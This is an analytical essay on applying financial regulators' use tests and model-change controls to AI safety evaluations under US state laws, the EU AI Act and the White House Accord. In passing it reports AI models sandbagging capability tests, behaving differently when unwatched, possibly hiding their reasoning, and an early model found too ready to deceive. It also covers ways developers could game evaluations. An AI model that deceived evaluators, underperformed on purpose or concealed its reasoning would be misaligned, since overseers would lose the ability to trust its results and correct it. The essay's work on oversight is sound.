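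The example depends on the regulator accepting crude evidence. If the regulator refused every project that lacked a detailed test, the bank would run that test, because $0.15 is better than nothing. The overall gain would also be $0.15. For AI, the example strengthens the case for setting a minimum standard of testing and presuming danger until a developer meets that standard.

### What a use test can reach

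The evidence does not support the prediction that firms will report risk accurately just because they use the same figures internally. Internal use helps when the people who rely on a figure lose from its errors and a supervisor can compare the figure with their decisions. The table sorts the main forms of gaming by whether these conditions hold, assuming that a supervisor enforces the use requirement on site.

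| Effect of a use test | Form of gaming | Example in finance or accounting | Counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks it | Filing one recorded figure and acting on another | A pricing tool with newer claims data than the filed risk model | Filing a score of 20 per cent and restricting access because of a score of 55 |
| Blocks it | Filing results from a model that nobody runs | ANZ's figure for operational risk | Filing a score for an AI model that the developer has replaced |
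| Makes it dearer | Leaving bad news out of the inputs | German banks' estimates for new loans | Weak elicitation or lenient grading |
| Makes it dearer | Choosing a lenient method | A less conservative way of simulating trading losses | Allowing one attempt per task and no tools |
| Makes it dearer | Keeping bad news from senior managers | Combined reports on trucks and parts | Showing executives only a pass or a fail |
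| Leaves it alone | Understating a risk that the users also want understated | Value-at-risk figures that set traders' limits | Scores that decide whether a product team can launch |
| Leaves it alone | Never producing the figure | The crude test in Leitner and Yilmaz's example | Not commissioning an uplift study |
| Leaves it alone | Changing what the figure is compared with | Generous counting of a bank's capital | Generous allowances for safeguards |
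| Leaves it alone | Moving the activity elsewhere | Obligations transferred to shadow reinsurers | Running the AI model through an affiliate outside the rules |

The forms of gaming that a use test discourages all require a firm to mislead some of its own people or keep its real views off the record. A developer that grades its hacking tests leniently also gives its security team a worse picture of what the AI model can do to the company's network. It can avoid this problem if a few people know the true results and privately correct for the lenient grading, as the German loan officers may have done.

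A change in what measurements are compared with is easy to overlook, because every reported measurement can be accurate. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* examines how banks responded when a 2011 European Banking Authority exercise pushed them to raise their capital ratios. The banks substantially increased the capital they reported without a matching rise in book equity or any reduction in risk. They did this by reducing the adjustments that regulation requires, which did not involve their risk models.

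An AI developer could do something similar with an accurate score that its managers use every day. Suppose an AI model completes 55 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and the threshold is 50. The developer might argue that its filters would stop a fifth of the successful attacks, and that the score should therefore count as 44. The regulator would then need evidence about the filters, such as an outside team's attempt to get the same attacks past them.

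## What AI developers must report and whether they act on it

A use test would add little if AI developers already had a legal duty to act on the evaluations they report. Several American states and the European Union now impose such duties, but these duties mostly require developers to follow rules they write themselves.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main requirements apply to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Broadly, these are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

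The framework has to describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, how it chooses safeguards based on its assessments, and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release an AI model or use it "extensively" inside the company. A developer therefore breaks the law if it promises tighter security for any model scoring above 50 and then does nothing when a model scores 55.

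But the developer could have promised much less, because the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. If a framework commits the developer only to discussing results in a committee, the developer can comply by holding the meeting. The developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

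When a large developer releases a new AI model, it must publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer does not have to include in its release report a test that its security team ran outside the framework, even if managers relied on it.

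Another clause might cover that test. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Suppose the developer in the earlier example published only its regulatory team's score of 20 per cent on the hacking tasks, but restricted its own staff's access because its security team had measured 55 per cent. The attorney general could argue that the report was misleading even though every number in it was accurate. The developer would reply that 20 per cent was the correct score for plain prompts, and that the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. It is hard to predict how a court would rule. A use test would make the case much simpler, because the attorney general would only have to show that managers had relied on a result the developer did not file.

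The attorney general would also have to find out about the 55. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found no independent way under SB 53 to verify what developers submit. The information would most likely come from an employee, since the law protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation. The penalty is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. If releasing an AI model a month early earned a developer $50 million, the maximum fine for one violation would be less than the average gain from a single day.

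New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, printed by the New York State Senate (2026), closely follows California's wording on frameworks, release reports and internal use. It adds a fine of up to $3 million for each repeat violation, and large developers must register with a new office and pay its running costs.

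That office will sit inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff will have colleagues who know how to examine a risk model. The office may also write rules, including additional reporting requirements. It could probably require developers to state, for each evaluation they report, who received the result and what those people decided. It is less clear whether the office could require developers to rely on the evaluation, because the bill refers specifically to reporting and publication.

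Illinois goes furthest of the three. Its SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

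Illinois also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a framework must include a review of risk assessments before release and before significant internal use. An auditor would presumably have to check that those reviews took place, which is closer to examining whether developers act on their evaluations than anything in the California or New York laws. But the auditor may have no grounds to object if a review was held after managers had fixed the release date.

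Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns clients that audit reports may expose "gaps between documented policies and actual practices" and become evidence in court. A supervisor enforcing a use test would want to find those gaps. Cooley suggests that clients review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. This advice is reasonable for clients, but it could lead companies to route frank discussions of test results through their lawyers, and an auditor may not be able to see them.

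### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning those that could cause harm on a very large scale. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. A Code of Practice, written with extensive input from AI companies, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

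Of all these rules, the Code's Safety and Security chapter most clearly requires developers to act on their evaluations. A signatory must decide in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept. It may continue to develop, release or use an AI model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. A signatory that found them unacceptable and went ahead would breach the Code, regardless of the commitments in its own framework.

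However, as Kwon and Casper note, signatories define the risk tiers and acceptance criteria themselves. They also decide whether a change to an AI model is material enough to require a new assessment. A developer could set its criteria so loosely that no realistic result would fail them. The Commission's AI Office could object, but it would have to argue about what level of risk is acceptable, which is harder than showing that a developer ignored its own rule.

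The AI Office receives much more than the American states do. For each AI model on the market, signatories submit a detailed report with evaluation results and a justification for accepting the remaining risks. According to Delaney and colleagues, the report must also describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other AI models. A supervisor could compare that description with the evaluations to see whether the developer tested the model for the work it was already doing.

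The penalties are also much larger. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluations of an AI model and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market. It could use these powers to investigate a provider it suspects of keeping a second set of evaluations. But it has had them for only four months, and neither the Act nor the Code treats relying on one evaluation and filing another as a breach in itself.

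### The White House Accord

The American federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its AI models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

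According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by then. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

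Under the Accord, the internal team and the board committee are supposed to make sure that the company fixes the problems they identify, which is a kind of duty to act. That wording suits a broken monitor better than a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities. An evaluation that shows an AI model can help someone build a weapon has worked properly, but the company still has to decide what to do with the model. The minimum standards due in January could settle this by listing which results lead to which limits.

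Even then, no regulator could enforce the Accord's terms, because it created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding but said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The Accord may still matter in practice, because an auditor already inside the company in 2027 could look at its decisions a year before Illinois requires anyone to do so.

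| Rules | What the developer reports | Duty to use the results | Who can check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Its framework, a summary of assessments at each release, and regular summaries on internal use | Follow its own framework | The attorney general, mainly with help from whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same, plus registration | Follow its own framework | A new financial services office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
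| Illinois, SB 315 (main duties from January 2028) | Nearly the same, plus a yearly audit report | Follow its own framework | An independent auditor and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Its framework and a detailed report on each AI model on the market | Signatories may proceed only if the risks meet their own criteria | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
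| White House Accord | A public roadmap, and reports to its own board | Fix problems that the checks identify | An auditor the company hires | None |

### AI models that never leave the company

All these rules work least well for internal deployment. When a developer releases an AI model, customers, researchers and competitors start to find out what it can do. Kwon and Casper point out that outsiders can't learn about a model this way if it is used only inside the company, so regulators can't tell which models exist, let alone which tests the developer ran on them. They describe the problem as circular, because a regulator needs information to establish that a system falls under its authority but often can't demand that information until it has established this.

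The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). But its ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could breach its duty to participate by running a powerful internal system for years, and escape detection unless it released the system or an employee spoke up.

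European law is more ambiguous. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper read this, together with one of the Act's introductory recitals, as covering most AI models that a developer connects to its internal systems. Delaney and colleagues consider the position less clear. The practical difference may be small for now, because even on the broader reading, developers must submit the detailed model report only when they put a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly sees the developer's general framework and any reports of serious incidents.

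California and New York explicitly cover internal use, but neither defines "extensive". A developer might have 50 engineers use a new AI model every day for a month and still call this testing. The reporting schedule also allows a period of internal use to fall entirely between two reports. Anthropic began using an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, six weeks later. If a developer reports every 91 days and starts using a model at a random point in that cycle, the chance of this is 54 per cent for a six-week period and 77 per cent for a three-week period.

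Delaney and colleagues propose a common format for reports on internal use that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the European Union. To argue that an AI model is safe to use internally, the developer would cover means, motive and opportunity for each of two threats: the model misbehaving by itself and an employee misusing it. Evidence about means includes scores on hacking tests and the share of real engineering tasks the model can complete in the company's own software. Evidence about motive includes tests of whether the model misbehaves when it appears that no one is watching. For opportunity, the developer would report how many people have access at each level, what the model may do and how well the monitoring works.

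Much of this evidence would also help a supervisor enforce a use test. If the report shows that an AI model's hacking score doubled while its permissions stayed the same, the supervisor can ask why the permissions didn't change. A technical annex would set out the prompts, supporting software and scoring rules, making weak elicitation easier to spot. Developers would have to present the best arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out.

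The proposed timing is less satisfactory. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a developer should send a comprehensive update within 14 days when a new AI model or an incident seriously undermines the previous argument for safety. That is much faster than a quarterly report, but a developer could still start using the model and justify it a week later. A use test would require the developer to evaluate the model before using it.

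Kwon and Casper also consider two ways to define when duties begin. The first is based on what an AI model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would track the danger well but depend on the developer's own account. The second is a threshold for the total computing power spent running the model, which would be easier to check but track the danger less closely. The first has an advantage for a use test, because a developer that tells its engineers to rely on a model would find it hard to claim to its regulator that the model is still an experiment.

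They mention a penalty that would also suit a use test. A regulator could stop a developer from releasing AI models until the developer showed that it was following the rules internally. Unlike a $1 million fine, this penalty would cost the developer more when the release was more valuable.

### What developers' frameworks commit them to

The state laws require developers to follow their own frameworks, so much of what a developer must do depends on how its framework is worded. The leading developers link test results to decisions in different ways.

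| Framework | What a high result leads to | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Safeguards the company plans for each level of capability, with regular risk reports | Covers AI models that could sabotage the company's own work |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | "High" capability requires safeguards before release; "Critical" capability also requires them during development | Covers important agents used only inside the company if they are a large advance |
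| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | A review of the case for safety before release | Extends the review to large internal deployments of AI models that could greatly speed up AI research |

OpenAI's rule is the easiest to check, because it ties a named category to a named decision. But the categories are defined in words, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model has reached one, on the advice of an internal safety group. The company has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

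Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised to stop training more capable AI models if it could not make them adequately safe. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that promise with public goals, risk reports and a narrower commitment to delay development in some circumstances. Anthropic argued that stopping while competitors carried on would not make the world safer. That may well be right, but the change shows a weakness in laws that enforce a company's own promises, because a developer can lawfully replace a promise it finds too burdensome before it has to keep it.

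In exchange, Anthropic committed to reporting more, and its reports include unwelcome facts. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which the company accidentally trained AI models against their written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its thinking. One affected Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic disclosed that it was unsure how far this had changed the model's reasoning. A company reporting purely for show would have had little reason to include this. Under a use test, Anthropic would also have had to show whether the managers who approved the model's internal use took that uncertainty into account.

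All three companies recognise the danger of internal use, but their commitments on it are less specific than those on release. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI wants safeguards to withstand malicious insiders and misbehaving AI models, and that Google describes its measures for high-stakes internal deployments as illustrative. An auditor would find it hard to show that a developer had broken a commitment worded like that.

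### Decisions that followed the results

Some evaluation results have clearly changed what developers did. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections for the first time, including filters aimed at biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and stronger defences against theft of the model. After testing the model, Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that it could significantly help people with basic technical training to develop such weapons. That was the threshold for the stricter protections, though Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed it.

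The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 is good evidence that Anthropic used its evaluation results to choose safeguards. Anthropic released that less capable model on the same day and under the same policy, but its results were different, and Anthropic kept it under the existing, lighter protections. This is about the strongest public evidence that a different result would have led to a different decision.

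OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm and was acting as a precaution. It later applied the same classification to GPT-5. The filters used as safeguards take computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, but OpenAI still put both products on sale.

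Holding back a product is more expensive. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's reason was that the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws by itself, and that wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or a desire for publicity. Still, a developer that gives up sales because of a model's measured abilities is probably taking the measurements seriously.

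The same case provides less evidence about internal deployment. Before staff began using the model in February, Anthropic ran a 24-hour review that included checks on whether the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities. A use test would require this kind of review before internal use, and few developers have described anything similar. But a day is enough only for quick, mostly automated tests, so Anthropic's employees worked with the model for six weeks while the company was still learning what it could do.

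These cases are also a biased sample. Developers announce when a result made them more cautious but have no reason to publicise a worrying result that they explained away, so public examples will make evaluations look more influential than they are. A supervisor with access to internal records could instead pick 20 decisions at random and count those that an evaluation had affected.

### Disputes over reporting

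The clearest example of a developer submitting one AI model for measurement and releasing another comes from a public leaderboard rather than a regulator. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it ranked second. The version that the public could download was different, and it ranked around 32nd when LMArena's operators tested it.

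Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and denied having trained its models on test questions. Its announcement had described the entry as an experimental chat version. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and changed its rules. The case shows that a developer can get a flattering result from a real, accurately recorded test by choosing which version to submit. It does not show that Meta kept a second set of safety evaluations, because the leaderboard measures popularity, not safety.

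Other disputes concerned missing or late safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. It said the initial release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and did not publish its report until August.

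A late report doesn't prove that the developer skipped the tests or ignored them, and Google said it had tested its model before release. But outsiders who see an evaluation only after the release can't be sure that it informed the decision to release. SB 53 has since made such delays much harder to defend in California by requiring developers to publish their reports no later than the release. It also defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so a developer can't escape the duty just by calling its model something else.

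The dispute most relevant to a use test arose under SB 53. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving OpenAI or undermining its controls. OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place, which the group said broke the Californian law.

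OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model was both highly capable at hacking and able to work independently over long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. Critics answered that the company could measure this ability only indirectly. The complaint was an advocacy group's allegation, not a finding by the attorney general.

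The two sides disagreed about what the hacking result obliged OpenAI to do, not about the result itself. OpenAI had published the result and acted on it in other ways, so it had not run the evaluation only for compliance. Under a use test, OpenAI would have had to write down before the evaluation which results would lead to which safeguards, and a supervisor could have asked it to clarify an ambiguous sentence months before it mattered. But a use test would not by itself have decided whether the safeguards were necessary. If OpenAI's managers had considered the result and honestly concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary, the company would probably have passed.

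### Whether any developer keeps evaluations only for compliance

None of these cases shows a developer keeping one set of safety evaluations for regulators and using another for its own decisions. Showing that would require two dated results for the same danger, one in a regulatory filing and a more worrying one in the record of an internal decision, and the public record contains no such pair. It does contain several decisions that followed from published evaluations, and several disputes about timing, wording and the choice of version.

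The lack of evidence that developers keep evaluations only for compliance is weak reassurance, because few people outside the companies could find any. American states receive summaries, the first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and the first evaluators to work inside AI companies concentrated on monitoring and incidents. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer follows this practice, and a 10 per cent chance that it would come to light within a year if so. After a year in which nothing emerges, the probability falls only to about 18 per cent. If supervisors could inspect the developer's decisions and had a 70 per cent chance of discovering the practice, a year without a discovery would reduce the probability to about 7 per cent.

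## How changes to models and evaluations are controlled

A developer can also end up with two sets of evaluations unintentionally. It files one set with the regulator, its AI models and testing methods change, and within a few months its staff are making decisions with tests that the regulator has never seen. Insurers have the same problem, though it develops more slowly, and European and British law deals with it by controlling how insurers change their internal models.

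### Major and minor changes

When a supervisor approves an internal model, it also approves the insurer's policy for changing that model. Article 115 of the Solvency II Directive, reproduced in EIOPA's *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models*, requires the policy to specify which changes are major and which are minor. The insurer needs prior approval to make a major change or alter the policy itself, but it can make minor changes without approval if it follows the policy.

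The insurer therefore writes the rule for which of its own changes need permission, and a lenient rule could leave the supervisor with few changes to approve. Most British insurers class a change as major if it moves the total capital requirement by more than a set percentage, according to the PRA's supervisory statement *Solvency II* (2024). The PRA prefers policies that also set thresholds for individual risks. A change that cuts the charge for storms by 30 per cent might move the total by only 4 per cent, because storms are one risk among many. The PRA also wants some changes to count as major whatever their effect on capital, such as a fundamentally new method for measuring a risk.

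The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/460* (2015) gives a supervisor 30 days to decide whether an insurer's application to change its model is complete, and six months from receiving the complete application to reach a decision. If the supervisor asks for more information or for adjustments, the insurer can ask it to pause the deadline. The application must show that the changed model would still meet every standard, including the use test.

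In Britain, the PRA (2018) normally expects each insurer to apply at most once a year, although an application can combine several major changes. While the insurer waits, it continues to calculate its capital requirement with the approved version of its model. It must also explain why it chose these changes over the other improvements in its development plan, which is a useful check on selective updating. An insurer that wants to raise its threshold for major changes has to show how the new threshold would have classified past ones. In SS1/24, the PRA (2024) sets out its expectations for model data, documentation, validation and changes.

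### Small changes that add up

Suppose an insurer's policy treats any change of 10 per cent or more as major. The insurer makes five changes, and each cuts its capital requirement by 4 per cent.

| Change | Capital requirement | Fall since the start | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | £500 million | – | – |
| First | £480 million | 4.0 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Second | £461 million | 7.8 per cent | 8 per cent |
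| Third | £442 million | 11.5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Fourth | £425 million | 15.1 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Fifth | £408 million | 18.5 per cent | 20 per cent |

The requirement ends up 18.5 per cent lower (0.96 to the fifth power is 0.815), although no single change comes near the threshold. To prevent this, supervisors treat minor changes as a major one once their combined effect is large enough. In the example, the insurer's third change takes the sum past 10 per cent and needs approval.

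The PRA suggests adding up the absolute sizes of the changes, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out unless the insurer can justify offsetting them. Suppose an insurer cut its capital requirement by 6 per cent with a new storm model and raised it by 6 per cent with a new interest-rate model. Its total requirement would barely change, but the changes would count as 12 per cent because it had rebuilt two important parts of its internal model.

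The count normally goes back to zero once a year, or when the PRA approves a major change. If an insurer cut its requirement by 4 per cent twice a year, the count would therefore never exceed 8 per cent, but after five years the requirement would be a third lower. The PRA encourages insurers to discuss their accumulated changes before they reset the count. It can also notice a long decline from the summaries insurers send it every quarter, which list all their major and minor changes with the reasons for them, and it can challenge any change that it thinks an insurer has wrongly called minor.

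Since the end of 2025, insurers have also had to send the PRA a yearly analysis of why their capital requirement changed, with evidence for each cause. The analysis is part of the Internal Model Ongoing Review, a programme of continuous checks that the PRA's *Solvency II internal models* (2024) introduced. It separates the effects of changes to the model from those of changes in the business, which a single capital figure combines.

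### Model drift

An internal model can become inaccurate even if nobody changes it, because the insurer's business and the outside world change. The PRA (2025) defines model drift as the risk that an internal model's capital requirements reflect the insurer's risks less well over time. Actuarial Post's *PRA consultation paper on SolvencyII approved internal model* reports that when the PRA first proposed to monitor drift, its main concern was that capital levels might drift downward as models evolved.

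The PRA looks for drift by comparing the internal model's result with measures the insurer didn't design, including the standard formula, the insurer's premiums and its best estimate of future claims. General insurers with an internal model have to send the PRA their standard-formula result every year, in private and without an external audit. The yearly calculation also keeps them ready to fall back on the formula.

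Suppose the insurer in the example has a standard-formula requirement of £600 million throughout, while its own figure falls from 83 per cent of that to 68 per cent. Selling part of its business would probably have lowered both figures, so the PRA has a reason to ask why only one fell. The insurer may have a good answer, such as a new reinsurance contract whose benefit the standard formula does not fully reflect. The comparison can't show which figure is right, and the PRA uses different tools for different kinds of insurer, but it reveals the fall even if the insurer has kept every change below its threshold.

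### Thresholds for banks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets the thresholds for changes to the credit risk models of banks in the European Union. A change is material, and needs the supervisor's approval, if it cuts a bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit risk by at least 1.5 per cent, or cuts those for the loans the model covers by at least 15 per cent. For example, a bank might have €100 billion of these assets, with €8 billion of them under one model. A change to that model that removes €1.3 billion cuts the total by only 1.3 per cent, but it cuts the model's share by 16 per cent, so the bank needs approval. Some kinds of change are material whatever their size. The bank must give two months' notice of less important changes, during which the supervisor can object, and it can report the least important ones afterwards.

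After ten years, the European Banking Authority (EBA) concluded that too many changes needed approval. Reviewing banks' applications had left supervisors less time for their own investigations, and the delays had kept banks from improving their risk models and using them effectively. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) therefore proposes to require notice instead of approval for many changes below the two thresholds, such as recalibrating a model on better data. Fundamental redesigns, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, would still need approval. The Commission has to endorse the draft before it becomes law.

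The EBA also took account of the new Basel floors. These reduce what banks can gain from a model change that makes their risks look lower, so supervisors don't need to review as many changes.

The draft requires a bank to notify the supervisor before it loosens the checks on its models, either by lowering the pass mark or by dropping a test without replacing it. If the bank makes its checks stricter, it can tell the supervisor afterwards. This is sensible because a bank seldom has a reason to make its own checks stricter than they need to be.

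Banks were already forbidden to split a material change into smaller ones. The draft adds that similar modifications to one model count as a single change, even if the bank introduces them one after another. But when a change affects several models, the bank may assess it separately for each. If a new method cut total risk-weighted assets by 1.2 per cent through each of four models, the bank would lower its total by 4.8 per cent without any one model's effect reaching the 1.5 per cent threshold. It would need approval only if the method cut one model's own share of risk-weighted assets by 15 per cent or was a fundamental change.

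### JPMorgan's new risk model

In January 2012, the American bank JPMorgan Chase adopted a risk model that halved one unit's reported risk. The unit was building a position that later lost more than $6 billion. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the case, summarised it in the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to the banking regulators.

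The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, in this case bets on whether large companies would repay their debts. In late 2011, senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost between $400 million and $516 million. Instead, they bought positions they expected to offset the existing ones, and between January and March the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

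The office's value-at-risk soon exceeded its limit of $95 million. According to the subcommittee's full report, the excess also pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days in a row, and the bank temporarily raised that limit. The office had been developing a new value-at-risk model, which the bank's internal reviewers approved at the end of January. The office's reported risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put it back within its limit and allowed the traders to keep buying.

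Staff ran the new model in a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own investigation later found a formula error that lowered the value-at-risk. The formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent, the change is 18 per cent of the average but only 9 per cent of the sum, so the market looked about half as volatile as it was. The error probably explains a good part of the fall in reported risk, though the new model's design also differed from the old one's.

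The bank stopped the trading on 23 March, but the losses continued. It first put the portfolio's first-quarter loss at $719 million. In May it went back to the old risk model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for that quarter from $67 million to $129 million. In July it added $660 million to the first-quarter loss, because the traders had overvalued their positions. By December the portfolio's total loss exceeded $6.2 billion, and the bank later paid $920 million in fines to American and British authorities.

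Another of the bank's risk models had given a much better warning. It estimated how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress, and the bank used it to calculate regulatory capital but not to manage everyday risk. At the end of February, it put the office's possible loss at $6.3 billion, more than three times its estimate seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The estimate came close to the final loss partly by luck, since the portfolio kept growing afterward and credit markets stayed fairly calm. But the sharp rise was a valid warning, and it came before the largest trades.

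Here the figure that managers relied on was worse than the one they produced for the regulator, which is the reverse of the usual worry about compliance-only figures. The bank already used the value-at-risk model, so a duty to use it would not have helped. A duty to explain differences between figures might have helped, because someone would have had to say why one measure of risk had halved while another had tripled. Levin asked regulators to reconsider whether banks should be allowed one set of value-at-risk models for regulation and another for managing risk, and saw no benefit in the practice.

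Notifying the regulator made no difference in this case. The bank's routine reports had mentioned both the breach and the new model's expected effect, but the subcommittee found that the regulator questioned neither.

### Waiting for approval

If a supervisor had insisted on six months to examine JPMorgan's new model, the bank would have had to keep using the old one until the summer. The traders would have had to reduce the portfolio or ask openly for a higher limit. Slow approval would have helped in this case because the new model was wrong and made the risk look smaller.

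Delay is harmful when the change is right. An insurer might discover in February, a month after sending the PRA its yearly application, that its internal model badly underestimates flood losses. If it had to wait until the following January to apply again, and the PRA then took six months, the correction would take effect 17 months after the discovery. The PRA can shorten the wait by allowing a second application in the same year, or require extra capital in the meantime. But until the change is approved, the insurer's underwriters will sensibly price flood cover with the new figures while its finance department has to report the old ones, so the insurer will have two sets of figures.

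Quick approval avoids this but lets a firm adopt whichever version makes it look safest. Much of the dilemma disappears if changes that make a firm look riskier take effect immediately and changes that make it look safer take effect after a delay. The drawback is that some of the delayed changes are genuine corrections, and holding them back hurts the firm.

### When the AI model and the test both change

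An insurer's business usually changes little from one month to the next, so when its capital figure moves sharply, the cause is often a change to its internal model. AI models change as fast as the tests used to evaluate them. A score that stays at 40 per cent could mean that neither has changed, or that the model has improved while the testing has become weaker.

Developers often test a version that differs from the one they release. When OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, it disclosed that human testers and the teams measuring dangerous capabilities had tested a near-final version, which it then trained further. OpenAI judged that the conclusions still applied. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it because it was too ready to deceive people. Anthropic reported that later training had largely fixed the problem,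 so a regulator who saw only Apollo's result would have overestimated the released model's tendency to deceive. A filing should identify the exact version behind each result and list what the developer changed afterwards.

Tests also become too easy. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of its cybersecurity tests. An AI model that completes 97 of 100 tasks can gain only three more points, even if it becomes far more capable. If a regulator made such a test hard to replace, developers would spend longer reporting scores that can barely rise. But switching to a harder test lowers the score, and a developer could use that drop to make a more dangerous AI model look safer.

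Better elicitation, such as improved software tools, can raise an AI model's score even when nobody has altered the model. Suppose a model completed 35 per cent of a set of hacking tasks in January, and in June the same model completes 52 per cent with better tools. It could have done this in January if someone had built the tools. Any safeguard with a threshold of 50 per cent should depend on the June result, even though the developer has released nothing new. This is the nearest thing in AI to model drift, because the evaluation on file becomes outdated as outsiders learn to get more out of the model.

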